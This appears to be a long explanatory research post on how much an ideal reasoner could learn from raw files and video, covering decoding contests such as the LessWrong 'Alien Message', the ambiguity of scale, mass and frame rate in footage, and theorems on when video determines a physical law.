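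Levin search takes about 10¹² steps to find a 20-bit program that runs for a million steps, or 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, it takes 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The search can therefore handle programs that are slow or never halt, but the time it needs still grows exponentially with program length. Only a language with short codes for useful ideas reduces that time. The search also needs a quick way to recognise a right answer, which is easy when a program must print a given file but much harder when the goal is a true theory.

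### Information that is present but out of reach

Encryption is the clearest example of how a file can contain information that a limited reasoner cannot extract. Suppose someone encrypts the apple video with a 256-bit key. A reasoner with unlimited computing power loses almost no information, because it can try all 2²⁵⁶ keys (about 10⁷⁷) and only one turns the file into smooth pictures. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all, unless it found a weakness in the cipher.

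If the key is instead random, the same length as the video, and used only once, every possible video of that length corresponds to some key. Even the unlimited reasoner then learns nothing about the apple. The two encrypted files could look equally random to a limited reasoner, although one contains nearly all the information in the original and the other contains none.

Finzi and colleagues make this precise for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit. The program's length measures the structure the observer can learn, and the rest of the description counts as noise. A string of n bits grown from a seed of k bits has only k bits of ordinary entropy. Yet they prove that, for any observer whose running time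 grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length, the noise is close to n bits and the learnable structure is close to zero. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.

Ordinary footage, such as a video of a falling apple, should be far easier to explain than this, because nobody designed it to hide the underlying physics. Experiments can help determine how much easier, and several people have set relevant puzzles.

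### Decoding contests

In the summer of 2022 a LessWrong user posted the "Alien Message", a binary file with a story about a friend at NASA, and gave the forum two weeks to work out what had produced the file. Readers could collaborate, and they solved it completely in two days.

The file held 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program that generated it reads the list from the start and adds new numbers to the end. If the next two numbers, a and b, are both between −2 and 2, it adds ab + 1, a − b and b − a, then moves forward two places. Otherwise it adds half of a and moves forward one place. The first two steps add 0.65 and 1.05, and the third adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

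One reader recognised the 64-bit blocks as floating-point numbers, the standard computer format for decimals. Others noticed that many numbers came in pairs of opposite sign. The solver saw that some numbers were half of an earlier one, found the remaining rules by experiment and wrote a program that reproduced the file exactly. They could confirm each discovery before making the next, as with the clicks of the lock.

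The organiser thought the puzzle had been too easy. The number format was standard, and the file recorded everything the system did, whereas real measurements usually sample a small part of something much larger. The system could also have been more complicated. The organiser added that using a cryptographic pseudorandom generator would be a trivial way to make such a puzzle nearly impossible.

A follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, asked for a program of similar length that used only integer arithmetic, logic and arrays. The author's script took nearly ten minutes to run, and the author expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one". By May 2024 nobody had posted a solution in the thread. This is only modest evidence of difficulty, since one commenter suspected that people had used up their effort and interest on the earlier puzzle, but it fits Levin's accounting. At ten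 million steps a second, a ten-minute run counts the same as about 32 extra bits of program, compared with about 10 for the thousand steps of the first puzzle. The author also explained that the first puzzle had been easy because each number was a simple function of two earlier ones, which let solvers find the pattern piece by piece.

In a larger test in 2016, the astrophysicist René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits as a pretend message from a star 50 light years away, as he reports in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (2018). The total is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits form seven pages, each 359 pixels wide and 757 high. The first page marks out the frame, the next counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and another lists prime numbers. The other four show a wave, an alien, a transmitter and a group of planets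 or moons. Each of these pictures has two large numbers above it, a length and a time in units built from the constants of nature. The numbers on the wave page calibrate these units, because they give the signal's wavelength and the 50 years it spent travelling.

Heller asked six questions, including the aliens' height (2.45 metres), their lifespan (180 years) and the age of their planetary system (6 billion years). In just over five weeks he received 66 correct solutions from 71 people. About half had worked independently, while the others had help from online discussion and spoilers. Heller also offered three hints, which revealed the prime factors, the fact that the message was a black-and-white picture and the number of pages.

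About 30 people sent in answers that were not fully correct, according to the Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016), which published the results. Neither the laboratory nor Heller counted the errors by question. Heller singled out the question of what kind of object the aliens live on as tricky, because he had encoded a distance of 0.26 times the Earth-Sun distance without deciding what it referred to. Many solvers also mistook the time on the wave page for the wave's period. Some noticed that the units differed from the standard Planck units by a factor of about 2.5, but most could still convert the later numbers correctly.

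The questions themselves helped solvers a good deal. Someone asked for a body height knows how to interpret a length printed above a picture of an alien. Heller concedes that no one has yet shown whether people would read the numbers correctly without such prompting. The solvers also shared his scientific knowledge, his conventions for drawing pictures and his idea of what an alien greeting should contain.

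### The dispute over raw files

The LessWrong argument was largely about whether a clever reader could decode a file without knowing its format. The optimist's example was a file of 1,572,864 bytes that nearly repeats every three bytes and also every 1,024 triplets. This suggests a grid 1,024 cells wide and 512 high, with three values per cell. A reader can also test other widths and keep the one that makes neighbouring cells most alike. The optimist then argued that the optics of a single frame would reveal much of physics, which is a far bolder claim than finding the grid.

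Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, tested the grid-finding step on the Arecibo message, a picture of 1,679 bits that astronomers sent into space in 1974. They arranged the bits in rows of many different widths and estimated the complexity of each arrangement. The complexity dropped sharply at the correct width of 23. With 3% of the bits randomised, a small dip remained, but more noise hid it. Enlarging each pixel into a six-by-six block made the method much more tolerant of noise. This is encouraging for webcam images, where neighbouring pixels are also alike. But the researchers think the picture's meaning would be essentially impossible to recognise without human context.

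The sceptic in the forum argument, who had worked with unfamiliar file formats, objected that real files rarely look like a grid. Video formats store most frames as changes to other frames, and good compression removes the repetitions that would reveal the format. Camera makers use undocumented formats and encrypt parts of some. Even an uncompressed image could be encoded in many ways, since there are 39,711 ways to divide 64 bits among four colour channels and 595,665 ways to divide them among five. Smoothness also cannot distinguish a picture from its mirror image, because both are equally smooth.

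The optimist granted that a modern video format might be harder to decode than everything else combined. Another participant replied that people normally give neural networks arrays of pixel values, not compressed files. That resolves the problem for Yudkowsky's webcam example, if the machine receives the pixels in order. It also fits *That Alien Message*, where the first 96 bits show that the message is uncompressed. The story therefore provides little evidence about compressed files, as do the contests, since none of them used a compressed video.

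The sceptic later built a test, *Eavesdropping on Aliens*, from 16,800,688 bits in an invented transmission format. A solver called Mateon1 noticed that the data fell into groups of seven bits, displayed the groups as shades of grey and kept only every fourth one. Within about an hour and a half, this produced a picture of crystallised bismuth. Mateon1 then found that the seventh bit was an error check, that four groups made up one pixel, and that the pixels followed the pattern of colour filters in a digital camera. The sceptic had expected that solvers would have to work out the transmission format before they could see anything, and admitted that this was a mistake.

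The optimist was right about finding the grid, but had also predicted that the best compression of such a file would contain a model of the scene, a renderer and a table of corrections. The best general-purpose compressor reduced the file to 760,584 bytes. Mateon1's best purpose-built method reached 712,439, only 6% less, and it had no model of the bismuth. Mateon1 estimated that the artificial noise alone took up about 465,000 bytes. The optimist withdrew an earlier claim that they could beat the best general compressors in a reasonable time. Mateon1 could name the object only because people on Earth already know what bismuth looks like, and the picture was a stock photograph.

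People have also decoded files that contain no picture. ACM Queue published a challenge based on the contents of a memory chip from a real but unfamiliar computer, and one group decoded them from the file alone in five days. Readers of machine code can recognize most wrong guesses about the instructions because those guesses turn the code into nonsense. The meaning of other data may be hard to confirm even when its order is easy to confirm. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a mock alien message for an art project called A Sign in Space. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), about 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but decoding it took more than a year.

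The solvers, a father and daughter, treated the bits as the starting state of a cellular automaton. After 6,625 steps, the scattered dots became a diagram of five amino acids, according to IFLScience's *Alien signal from Mars finally decoded one year on*. Daniela DePaulis confirmed in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that this was the intended solution. The diagram's intended meaning remained unsettled, and she told KVIA that people might never agree on exactly what it means.

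The sceptic's best example was telemetry, the stream of readings that a machine sends back from its sensors. A reader might discover that every twentieth byte begins a slowly changing four-byte value and still not know whether it is a temperature, a pressure, or a raw count that can't be interpreted without the manufacturer's conversion table. The sceptic had prepared a telemetry file for the bismuth contest but used the photograph instead, so this part of the dispute went untested. More computing power would help a reader find the columns and the relations between them, but it would not show whether a column of pressures was in kilopascals or pounds per square inch unless something else in the file depended on the unit.

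## Can a video show how big, how heavy or how fast things really are?

A video of a falling apple, like a column of pressure readings, does not by itself specify physical units. Without calibration, the reasoner can measure only in pixels and frames, not in metres, kilograms or seconds.

### Size and distance

The simplest model of a camera is a closed box with a pinhole in front and a flat screen behind. If a point in the scene is X metres to one side of the camera's line of sight and Z metres in front of the pinhole, its image appears at a distance x from the centre of the screen:

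x = fX / Z

Here f is the focal length, which in this model is the distance from the pinhole to the screen. If we multiply every length in the scene by the same number s, X and Z become sX and sZ, the factors of s cancel, and x stays the same. An apple half as wide at half the distance therefore produces the same picture, as long as its surroundings shrink with it. This is why Bieler, Günel and colleagues (2019), in *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video*, call the problem of finding real sizes with one camera "ill-posed".

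The cancellation holds in each frame, so it also holds for a whole video if every movement shrinks in proportion. Multiplying every length by s without changing the timing also multiplies every speed and acceleration by s. A falling apple 8 cm wide on Earth accelerates at 9.81 m/s², or about 123 of its own widths per second squared. On the Moon, where gravity is 1.62 m/s², an apple 1.3 cm wide would accelerate at the same rate relative to its width. If the camera is 2 metres from the Earth apple and 33 cm from the Moon apple, and everything else in the two rooms is scaled in the same proportion, the two videos will be identical in every frame.

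The reasoner can therefore infer the ratio g/w from the fall, where g is the strength of gravity and w is the apple's width, but not g or w separately. Sharper or longer footage only makes the estimate of the ratio more precise. A moving camera doesn't help either unless the reasoner knows how fast it moves, because the video would look the same if the camera's path shrank in proportion to everything else.

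People looking with one eye face the same ambiguity. According to *Multisensory Integration and Internal Models for Sensing Gravity Effects in Primates*, a review of research on the sense of gravity, the acceleration of a falling object's image on the retina varies inversely with the object's distance from the eye, so judging gravity by sight also requires estimating that distance. People are also about five times worse at telling accelerations apart than speeds.

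### Frames without a clock

So far the reasoner has known the frame rate. Without it, the reasoner can measure the acceleration only in widths per frame squared, which is g/(wF²) for a camera that records F frames per second. For the 8 cm apple at 30 frames per second, this comes to 0.136. Many other scenes give the same number, and with the camera at the right distance they give the same frames:

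| Place | Width of apple | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 8 cm | 30 |
| Earth | 2 cm | 60 |
| Moon | 1.3 cm | 30 |
| Moon | 8 cm | 12.2 |

Video files usually state a frame rate, but this is the playback rate, which differs from the recording rate in slow motion and time-lapse. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, trained a neural network to estimate the true rate from the motion in a video. They resampled footage with reliable timing into 465,535 clips at rates from 2 to 240 frames per second. On 4,000 test clips from separate sources, a version of the network limited to rates between 12 and 60 was off by 9% on average, and a version covering the full range by 21%. General-purpose models that handle both images and text were off by at least 40%, and one estimated 30 frames per second for every clip.

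This is consistent with the table because the training footage included people and road traffic, and the network presumably learned how fast such things usually move, which is a form of calibration. The remaining error has a larger effect on acceleration, which depends on the square of the frame rate. If the estimated rate is 9% too high, the estimated acceleration is 19% too high.

### Friction and mass

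Forces raise a similar problem. When a block slides across a level floor, friction slows it with a force μmg, where m is the block's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly the two surfaces grip. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the motion therefore determines the product μg but not μ or g separately. A block that slows at 1.96 m/s² could have a coefficient of 0.2 on Earth or about 1.2 on the Moon.

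A reasoner can separate friction from gravity by watching a block slide up a slope and back down. On a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, the block slows at g(sin θ + μ cos θ) on the way up and speeds up at g(sin θ − μ cos θ) on the way down. The ratio of these accelerations does not depend on g or the scale of the picture. On a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.2, the ratio is 2.06. A reasoner that measured this ratio and the angle could work out the coefficient, but it still would not know g in metres per second squared.

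Mass has dropped out of all these formulas. It also drops out of free fall, because gravity pulls an object of mass m with a force mg, giving it an acceleration of mg/m, or g. A lead apple and a real one therefore fall identically in a vacuum.

A collision is more informative because the two objects push on each other equally hard. Each object's mass times its change in velocity is then the same size, which gives:

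mass of A / mass of B = B's change in velocity / A's change in velocity

Suppose ball A, moving at 6 pixels per frame, runs straight into ball B, which is at rest. Afterwards A moves at 3 pixels per frame and B at 6, both in the original direction. A lost 3 and B gained 6, so A is twice as heavy as B. The balls approached each other at 6 and separated at 3, so the coefficient of restitution, a measure of bounciness, is 0.5. If both balls are at the same distance from the camera, neither result depends on the scale or the frame rate. But the collision gives only the ratio of the masses, so the balls could weigh 2 grams and 1 gram, or 2 tonnes and 1 tonne.

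*SMASH* (Monszpart, Thuerey and Mitra, 2016) describes a working system built on this principle. The system took smartphone video of two objects colliding in mid-air, the frame rate, the camera's projection, 3D models of the objects and the value 9.81 m/s² for gravity. Each object follows one parabola before the collision and another after it, so the system fitted four parabolas, along with the objects' spins, while requiring momentum to be conserved. This worked even when a curtain hid the collision. The system recovered the mass ratio and the coefficient of restitution, but the paper states that absolute masses are impossible to compute without a reference measurement.

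Later work has improved the test data but has not removed this limit. For *IRIS*, Khanbayov, Barhdadi and colleagues (2026) recorded 240 high-resolution videos of eight kinds of motion, including a ball hitting a pyramid of 15 cones and pendulums striking each other. They use a checkerboard of known size to set the scale, and the known value of gravity to calculate the friction of a sliding cone. Their equations treat colliding objects as though a spring always connected them, so they give an effective strength of interaction, which is harder to interpret than the mass ratio in SMASH.

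Movement alone doesn't determine how heavy things are, because multiplying every mass, force and stiffness in a scene by the same number leaves every movement unchanged. One known mass is enough to work out the mass of anything that collides with it.

### Using gravity or a ball as a ruler

A fall gives g/w, so knowing either g or w is enough to find the other. Bieler and colleagues assumed Earth's gravity and solved for size. An object dropped from rest falls 4.9 metres in the first second, so if its image moves 490 pixels in that time, each pixel corresponds to one centimetre. They filmed 12 people jumping and running, tracked each person's centre of mass while they were airborne, and took the frame rate from the video file. For jumps, the average error in estimated height was as low as 3.9 cm, compared with 6.5 cm for an earlier method that judged height from appearance. If the video showed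 a 1.7-metre astronaut jumping on the Moon, the same calculation would give a height of more than 10 metres, because it assumes Earth's gravity.

*MonoPhysics* (Rho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) infers the scale of soft objects from their physical behaviour. The program builds a three-dimensional model of the object from the first frame, simulates its fall and impact, and compares the result with the rest of the video. One adjustable number moves the model nearer to or farther from the camera and resizes it so that it still matches the first frame. Because this changes the simulated motion, the program can adjust the number until the simulation fits the footage. Starting from several wrong distances, the program ended up close to the right one. Without this adjustment, the program could not correct the initial error.

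The program, though, relies on the researchers to supply the camera's position, the ground plane, the type of material and the object's density, which motion alone cannot separate from its stiffness. The ground plane itself provides scale, because an object that touches it must be at a particular distance from the camera. All the test videos show objects falling onto a flat surface, and a fall under known gravity can already reveal scale. The researchers acknowledge that scale may be harder to recover in other scenes.

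The evidence on stiffness is also mixed. On 12 simulated elastic objects, the program's median error in the logarithm of stiffness was 0.45, slightly better than the 0.51 of a method that used twelve cameras. Always guessing the middle of the range the true values were drawn from would have given 0.57. The program beat guessing by much more on a second set of elastic objects (0.31 against 1.11), but guessing did better on modelling clay.

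*On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines theorems about what video can identify with experiments. In two of the experiments, the researchers filmed a ball of known size dropped from several heights and tried to measure gravity. In the side view, the 6.7 cm wide ball covered 88 pixels in a still image, so one pixel corresponded to 0.76 mm. A neural network learned to turn each frame into a position, under the constraint that the acceleration was constant. The researchers trained it 25 times, using five sets of six clips and five random starting points for each set. After calibration, the estimates of gravity averaged 9.37 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.77.

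For the overhead view, they mounted a camera about 2 metres above the ground, so the ball appeared to shrink as it fell. The ball's distance from the camera is inversely proportional to its apparent radius. To convert this to metres, they used the intended release heights (1.0, 1.2 or 1.4 metres) in seven frames. They estimated gravitational acceleration at 10.15 m/s², with a standard deviation of only 0.03.

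The overhead figure misses the accepted 9.81 by about 0.34, nearly 12 times its standard deviation, even though it looks far more precise. The standard deviation of 0.03 measures how repeatable the training is, because it comes from five training runs that used the same 14 videos and seven calibration frames and differed only in the network's random starting values. An error in a release height would affect all five runs in the same way, so it would not show up in the spread. The researchers did not separately measure the ball's height in the calibration frames, and an error of 1.3 cm in the 40 cm between the lowest and highest positions would be enough to explain the whole discrepancy.

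The estimate also depended heavily on which videos were used. Smaller subsets of the same 14 videos gave averages from 8.84 to 10.73 m/s², although the standard deviation within each subset never exceeded about 0.11. With the full set, a different starting value for one coefficient gave 9.83, very close to the accepted figure. But that coefficient should come out as 2 if the perspective is right, and in those runs it was 2.26, compared with 2.07 in the main result, so the good value for gravity looks partly like luck. The side-view spread of 0.77 is a better guide to the real uncertainty because it includes the effect of changing the training videos, but it still leaves out errors in the ball's measured width, which all 25 runs shared.

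Wang and colleagues also analysed pendulum videos from IRIS. A pendulum's swing depends on g/L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. They found that g/L was 19.05 per second squared. With Earth's gravity, this gives a length of 51.5 cm, close to the measured 50 cm. With the Moon's gravity, the same swing would imply a pendulum 8.5 cm long.

### Where physics depends on size

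The easiest way to find the scale of an ordinary video is to recognise something in it. Doors, hands and apples come in a limited range of sizes, so a reasoner that knows those sizes can make a fair guess. Such guesses tend to err toward the average, as Bieler and colleagues found with methods that estimate people's height from their appearance. They can also fail completely if the video shows a doll's house, where familiar objects are much smaller than usual. A reasoner that starts with no knowledge of the world can't use this method.

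Physics offers other clues because, unlike geometry, it changes with scale. Galileo noticed that when an animal or a building grows in proportion, its weight increases with the cube of its height but the strength of its supports increases only with the square. An ant the size of an elephant would collapse under its own weight, according to West Texas A&M University's *Science Questions with Surprising Answers* (2013). The sand in an hourglass shrunk to the size of a bacterium would stick to the walls.

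The shape of a water drop can distinguish the Earth apple from the Moon apple. Surface tension pulls a drop into a ball and gravity flattens it. For a given liquid, gravity's effect relative to surface tension depends on gd², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the drop's width. A drop 4 mm wide on the Earth apple would be visibly flattened. The matching drop on the Moon apple, in a pressurised room where water stays liquid, would be 0.66 mm wide and almost perfectly round, because gravity's relative effect would be about 220 times weaker. The picture shows the drop's width as a fraction of the apple's width, w, so the reasoner can combine gd² from the drop's shape with g/w from the fall and solve for both g and w.

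The bent blade of grass that Yudkowsky mentioned could serve the same purpose. For a blade of a given shape and material, bending depends on g times its length, so the Moon version would bend about 37 times less. This calculation requires the stiffness and density of grass, just as the drop calculation requires the surface tension of water.

Air drag is often a weak clue to size. In the same air, a miniature apple of the same density as a full-sized one would lose nearly the same fraction of its acceleration after falling the same number of its own widths. Size makes much more difference to how very small objects fall, because the air's viscosity then dominates the drag. A fog droplet a hundredth of a millimetre across sinks at about 300 of its own widths per second, while a raindrop 2 mm across falls at more than 3,000.

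Drag is more useful for inferring mass, because its effect on the apple's acceleration depends on how dense the apple is compared with air. After a fall of one metre, drag has reduced an ordinary apple's acceleration by a little over 1%. For a hollow copy with a quarter of the mass, the reduction would be about 5%. If the reasoner knows the density of air and the size of the apple, it can calculate the apple's mass in kilograms from this reduction, though the measurement would have to be much better than those of Wang and colleagues.

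The wavelength of light sets only a weak lower limit on an object's size. Ordinary lenses cannot resolve details much smaller than half a wavelength, or about a quarter of a thousandth of a millimetre, so an apple that shows sharp detail across 100 pixels must be at least a fortieth of a millimetre wide. Unlike a pinhole, a lens also blurs objects outside its range of focus, and the amount of blur depends on actual distances. However, Bieler and colleagues note that converting blur into metres requires a special camera or several images taken at different focus settings.

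### What is lost with only ratios

All these clues rely on facts from outside the video, such as the surface tension of water. Without such facts, the reasoner can infer only numbers without units, such as the coefficient of friction or the ratio of two masses.

Ratios are often enough to find the form of a law. If two balls start from rest at heights h₁ and h₂, their falling times satisfy t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂, so a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to fall. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to test AI video generators, because the strength of gravity, the scale, the focal length and the frame rate all cancel if the balls are at the same distance from a fixed camera. A reasoner could find the same relation in real footage and conclude that both balls had the same constant acceleration,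 without knowing what a metre or a second is.

The reasoner does not need the metre, which is a human convention. It could describe the apple's width as a multiple of the width of an atom. The 8 cm apple is roughly 800 million hydrogen atoms wide and the 1.3 cm apple about 130 million. This ratio is a physical fact about the apple, but the fall alone does not reveal it. The reasoner could predict the rest of the fall without knowing the ratio, but to predict the shape of a water drop on the apple's skin, it would need to know which of the two apples it was watching.

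## When does a video determine the law behind a motion?

So far the reasoner has known which quantity to measure and which law it obeys, but a file of pixels provides neither. The reasoner must choose a coordinate, a rule that turns each frame into a number, and then find an equation that describes how that number changes. The two choices depend on each other, and a poor coordinate can make a wrong equation fit perfectly.

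When a pendulum swings through a small angle without friction, its angle and the height of its bob both follow sine waves. The height goes through two cycles for each cycle of the angle because the bob rises at both ends of the swing. Measured from the middle of its range, the height obeys the same kind of equation as the angle, but with four times the stiffness. A reasoner that mistook the height for the angle would conclude that the pendulum was a quarter of its real length, which would be consistent with every frame.

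From a single fall, the reasoner can make the worse mistake of concluding that an apple is not accelerating at all. An apple dropped from rest has fallen distances in the ratio 1:4:9 after one, two and three equal intervals. If the reasoner uses the square root of the distance as its coordinate, the values are 1, 2 and 3, which grow at a constant rate. Pixel height avoids this error because it is proportional to real height when the camera looks from the side, but the reasoner has to know how a camera works to be sure of that. Some footage offers no such obvious choice of coordinate, as when a ball falls away from an overhead camera and mainly its apparent size changes.

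### Three velocities at every position

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, worked out when footage rules out distortions like these. They consider one quantity z, such as an angle, that obeys the equation of a damped oscillator:

z″ + az′ + bz = 0

Here z′ is the velocity, z″ is the acceleration, a measures the damping and b the stiffness. For a pendulum with small swings, b is g/L, the strength of gravity divided by the length. A neural network turns each frame into a number w, and the program adjusts the network and two coefficients, A and B, until w obeys an equation of the same form:

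w″ + Aw′ + Bw = 0

The network is never given the true value of z. The only assumption is that w depends smoothly on z alone, so w = f(z) for some unknown function f. This function might just multiply z by a constant, or it might be nonlinear, as it is when w is the height of the bob.

The theorem applies if the footage shows z passing through every position in some range at three or more different velocities. Then f is a straight line over that range, A equals a, and B equals b.

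The proof takes only a few lines. Write v for the velocity z′. By the chain rule, w′ = f′(z)v and w″ = f″(z)v² + f′(z)z″, where f′ is the slope of f and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Putting these into the equation for w, and using the true law to replace z″, gives:

f″(z)v² + (A − a)f′(z)v + [Bf(z) − bzf′(z)] = 0

At each position, everything in this equation except v is fixed, so it is a quadratic in v. Three different velocities satisfy it, but a quadratic has at most two roots unless all its coefficients are zero, so all three coefficients must be zero. The first gives f″ = 0, so f is a straight line. If the network does not give every frame the same number, the slope of that line is not zero, and the second coefficient gives A = a. The third then gives B = b.

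This argument doesn't apply to the bob's height because a frictionless pendulum passes through each position at only two velocities, equal in size and opposite in direction, so the quadratic can have both as roots without being zero everywhere. A single fall gives only one velocity at each height.

Friction helps because a lightly damped pendulum slows down over time, so it crosses a given position near the centre at a different speed each time. One clip is then enough, and Wang and colleagues prove that two full periods always suffice. In one simulation, the condition held after 1.1 periods, which was also when the estimates became accurate. Damping also rules out the quarter-length pendulum, because the height of the bob no longer obeys any equation of this form.

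Heavy damping has the opposite effect. A door with a strong closer returns to rest without swinging back and forth, so it passes each position at most twice. The reasoner then needs three clips with different starting conditions, so that the three velocities come from separate motions. In one set of simulations, a and b were both 4. Three clips that met the condition gave estimates of 4.04 and 4.02, while three clips that failed it gave 2.76 and 2.35. The wrong estimates varied little between training runs, so comparing runs would not have revealed the error.

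The condition guarantees success, but the method can succeed without it. The program also recovered the coefficients of an undamped pendulum almost exactly, although such a pendulum never has three different velocities at the same position. The researchers point out that the program fits a finite number of frames, and that fitting a sampled sine wave has a unique solution very close to the true one. That explains why the coefficients come out right once the network has found the angle. It doesn't rule out the network tracking the pendulum's height instead, which oscillates at twice the frequency, so the network presumably settled on the angle because it was easier to learn.

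A network that outputs 0 for every frame also satisfies the equation, whatever the coefficients. When the researchers did nothing to prevent this, the estimated stiffness of a lightly damped pendulum was −0.0004 instead of 4.0016. They solved the problem by penalising the network whenever its output varied too little.

They also tried the method on real footage of pendulums 0.45, 0.90 and 1.50 metres long. The estimates were 0.50, 0.97 and 1.60 metres, which are 7% to 11% too long. An older method in the comparison gave 1.01 metres for all three, which was close only for the middle pendulum.

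### Laws that are not linear

Many real forces are not proportional to displacement. A September 2026 follow-up by Wang and colleagues, the paper with the falling-ball measurements, extended the theorem to laws in which the damping and the restoring force can vary with position in any continuous way. The three-root argument still works, so the coordinate must again be right up to a shift and a change of scale. For some nonlinear laws, though, changing the scale also changes the coefficients.

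The Duffing oscillator is the clearest example. It describes a spring that gets stiffer or softer as it stretches:

z″ + δz′ + αz + βz³ = 0

If the network measures position on a different scale, so that w = λz, the same motion obeys:

w″ + δw′ + αw + (β/λ²)w³ = 0

Rescaling length by a factor λ leaves the damping δ and the stiffness α unchanged, along with the sign of β, which shows whether the spring stiffens or softens. The size of β does depend on the scale, and changing from metres to centimetres (λ = 100) makes it 10,000 times smaller. No amount of footage can determine β in physical units, but a single known displacement is enough to calibrate it. If the law has a further term γz⁵, γ also depends on the scale, but the ratio γ/β² does not.

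A pendulum with wide swings needs no such calibration. Its restoring force is proportional to the sine of its angle in radians. This proportionality fails if the angle is measured on any other scale, so the law determines the scale.

Shifting the origin can be more confusing than changing the scale. The equation z″ + z + z² = 0 describes a force that pulls a nearby object towards zero. If w = z + 1, the same motion obeys w″ − w + w² = 0, in which the force near zero pushes the object away. Both equations are correct because the force vanishes at two positions, one stable and one unstable, and each equation places zero at a different one. The video shows both kinds of behaviour if the object travels far enough, but it cannot show which position should be called zero.

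The researchers tested these predictions on simulated videos of six kinds of law, with 100 training runs for each. After they allowed for the permitted changes of coordinate, the median error in the coefficients was between 0.31% and 2.56%.

### When drag looks like distortion

Air drag at ordinary speeds grows with the square of the velocity and always opposes the motion, so its term in the equation is proportional to v|v|. A nonlinear distortion of the position coordinate adds a term proportional to v². If everything in the footage moves in one direction, the two terms have the same form, and the reasoner can fit the footage equally well with more drag and less distortion, or the reverse. To separate them, it needs at least four velocities at each position, including both directions.

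Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a cart on a spring, using 50 training runs for each pattern of motion:

| Velocities at each position | Median coordinate error | Median error in drag |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, six speeds | 1.18% | 44.97% |
| Two directions, one speed | 1.08% | 6.95% |
| Two directions, two speeds | 1.07% | 1.34% |

The coordinate was almost equally good in all three cases, so checking position alone would not have revealed the problem. Even six speeds did not help when they were all in the same direction.

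Because falling apples all move in one direction, a reasoner cannot tell drag from camera distortion, however many apples it watches, if it allows the camera to distort height in any smooth way and the strength of drag to vary with height. Estimating an apple's mass from its drag therefore depends on trusting the camera's geometry. An apple thrown upwards would help, since it passes the same heights in both directions.

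Some coordinates distort a motion in a way that shows up in the law. When a pendulum is viewed from the side, its horizontal position is proportional to the sine of its angle, so the equation for that position has an extra v² term. The researchers let the program fit this term and used it to calculate a new coordinate in which the term disappears. For a simulated pendulum, this reduced the coordinate error from 5.6% to 0.3%. They used the same correction for the ball they filmed from above.

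The theorems assume perfect, continuous data, so meeting the velocity condition does not ensure an accurate answer. In a further test, three simulated clips of pendulums released from 50, 60 and 70 degrees supplied the three required velocities, but the estimated restoring force was still 9.6% off. Adding a second version of each clip, with the same motion but different noise and brightness, reduced the error to 3.8%. The extra clips contained no new velocities, so the improvement must have come from more images of the same positions.

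### A real pendulum

Wang and colleagues also tested the program on real footage, using 30 recordings of a 0.50-metre pendulum from IRIS, the collection of physics videos described earlier. The pendulum was released from 20, 45 and 90 degrees, ten times each. The program learned from three videos at a time, one for each angle, and the researchers checked its coordinate on the other 27.

The estimate of 0.515 metres mentioned earlier came from these runs, with Earth's gravity given, and was about 3% too long. With the linear equation, which is accurate only for small swings, the estimate was 0.565 metres. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, and a model that ignores this fits the extra time with a longer pendulum.

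The linear estimates were more than six centimetres off, although their standard deviation was only half a millimetre. As with the ball filmed from above, the estimates' consistency did not show that they were accurate. Here they could be checked against a tape measure, but a reasoner with only the video would have to notice that the linear model fitted the motion less well.

### What the theorems assume

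Both papers specify the family of laws before the program processes any video. The program finds the coefficients of a damped oscillator or a Duffing spring, but it does not establish that the object is one. A good fit does not show that the family is right, because another family might fit the same footage.

The theorems also cover only one moving quantity. An object moving along a line passes through every position in some interval, so the footage can test the coordinate throughout that interval. In two or more dimensions, any finite number of paths leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues prove that someone could bend the coordinates inside a gap without changing any position, velocity or acceleration along the paths. Learning the laws of a thrown ball or a double pendulum may still be possible, but it takes stronger assumptions about the coordinates or the law.

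The third assumption is that the same position always looks the same in the video, which is reasonable if the camera, lighting and background stay fixed. The falling-ball videos in IRIS violated it because the balls or the camera's framing differed between settings, so the researchers filmed their own. Simulations in the earlier paper suggest that small violations do little harm. The estimates stayed accurate with background noise and a shaky camera, but stronger disturbances that changed over time could ruin them.

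Ordinary footage rarely satisfies all three assumptions. An ideal reasoner could relax them by considering many laws and many descriptions of the camera at once, as Solomonoff induction does. But the more possibilities it considers, the more ways distorted coordinates can fit the footage, and the reasoner must rely on its prior or on more varied motion to exclude them.

### Finding the variables and the equation

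Programs that search for the equation itself have a longer history. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that searched measurements of moving objects for formulas whose value stayed constant, such as total energy. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* cited the program that year as something like a proof of concept for Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple.

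The commenter Silas Barta objected that people running such a demonstration can give the machine "89 of the 90 bits" of the right hypothesis and then celebrate when it finds the last one. The program received positions and velocities, so people had reduced the visual data to a few relevant variables. They had also picked heavy objects and short recordings, so air drag hardly mattered, and had told the program to look for conserved quantities. Yudkowsky agreed that the result did not support his claim and called it "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

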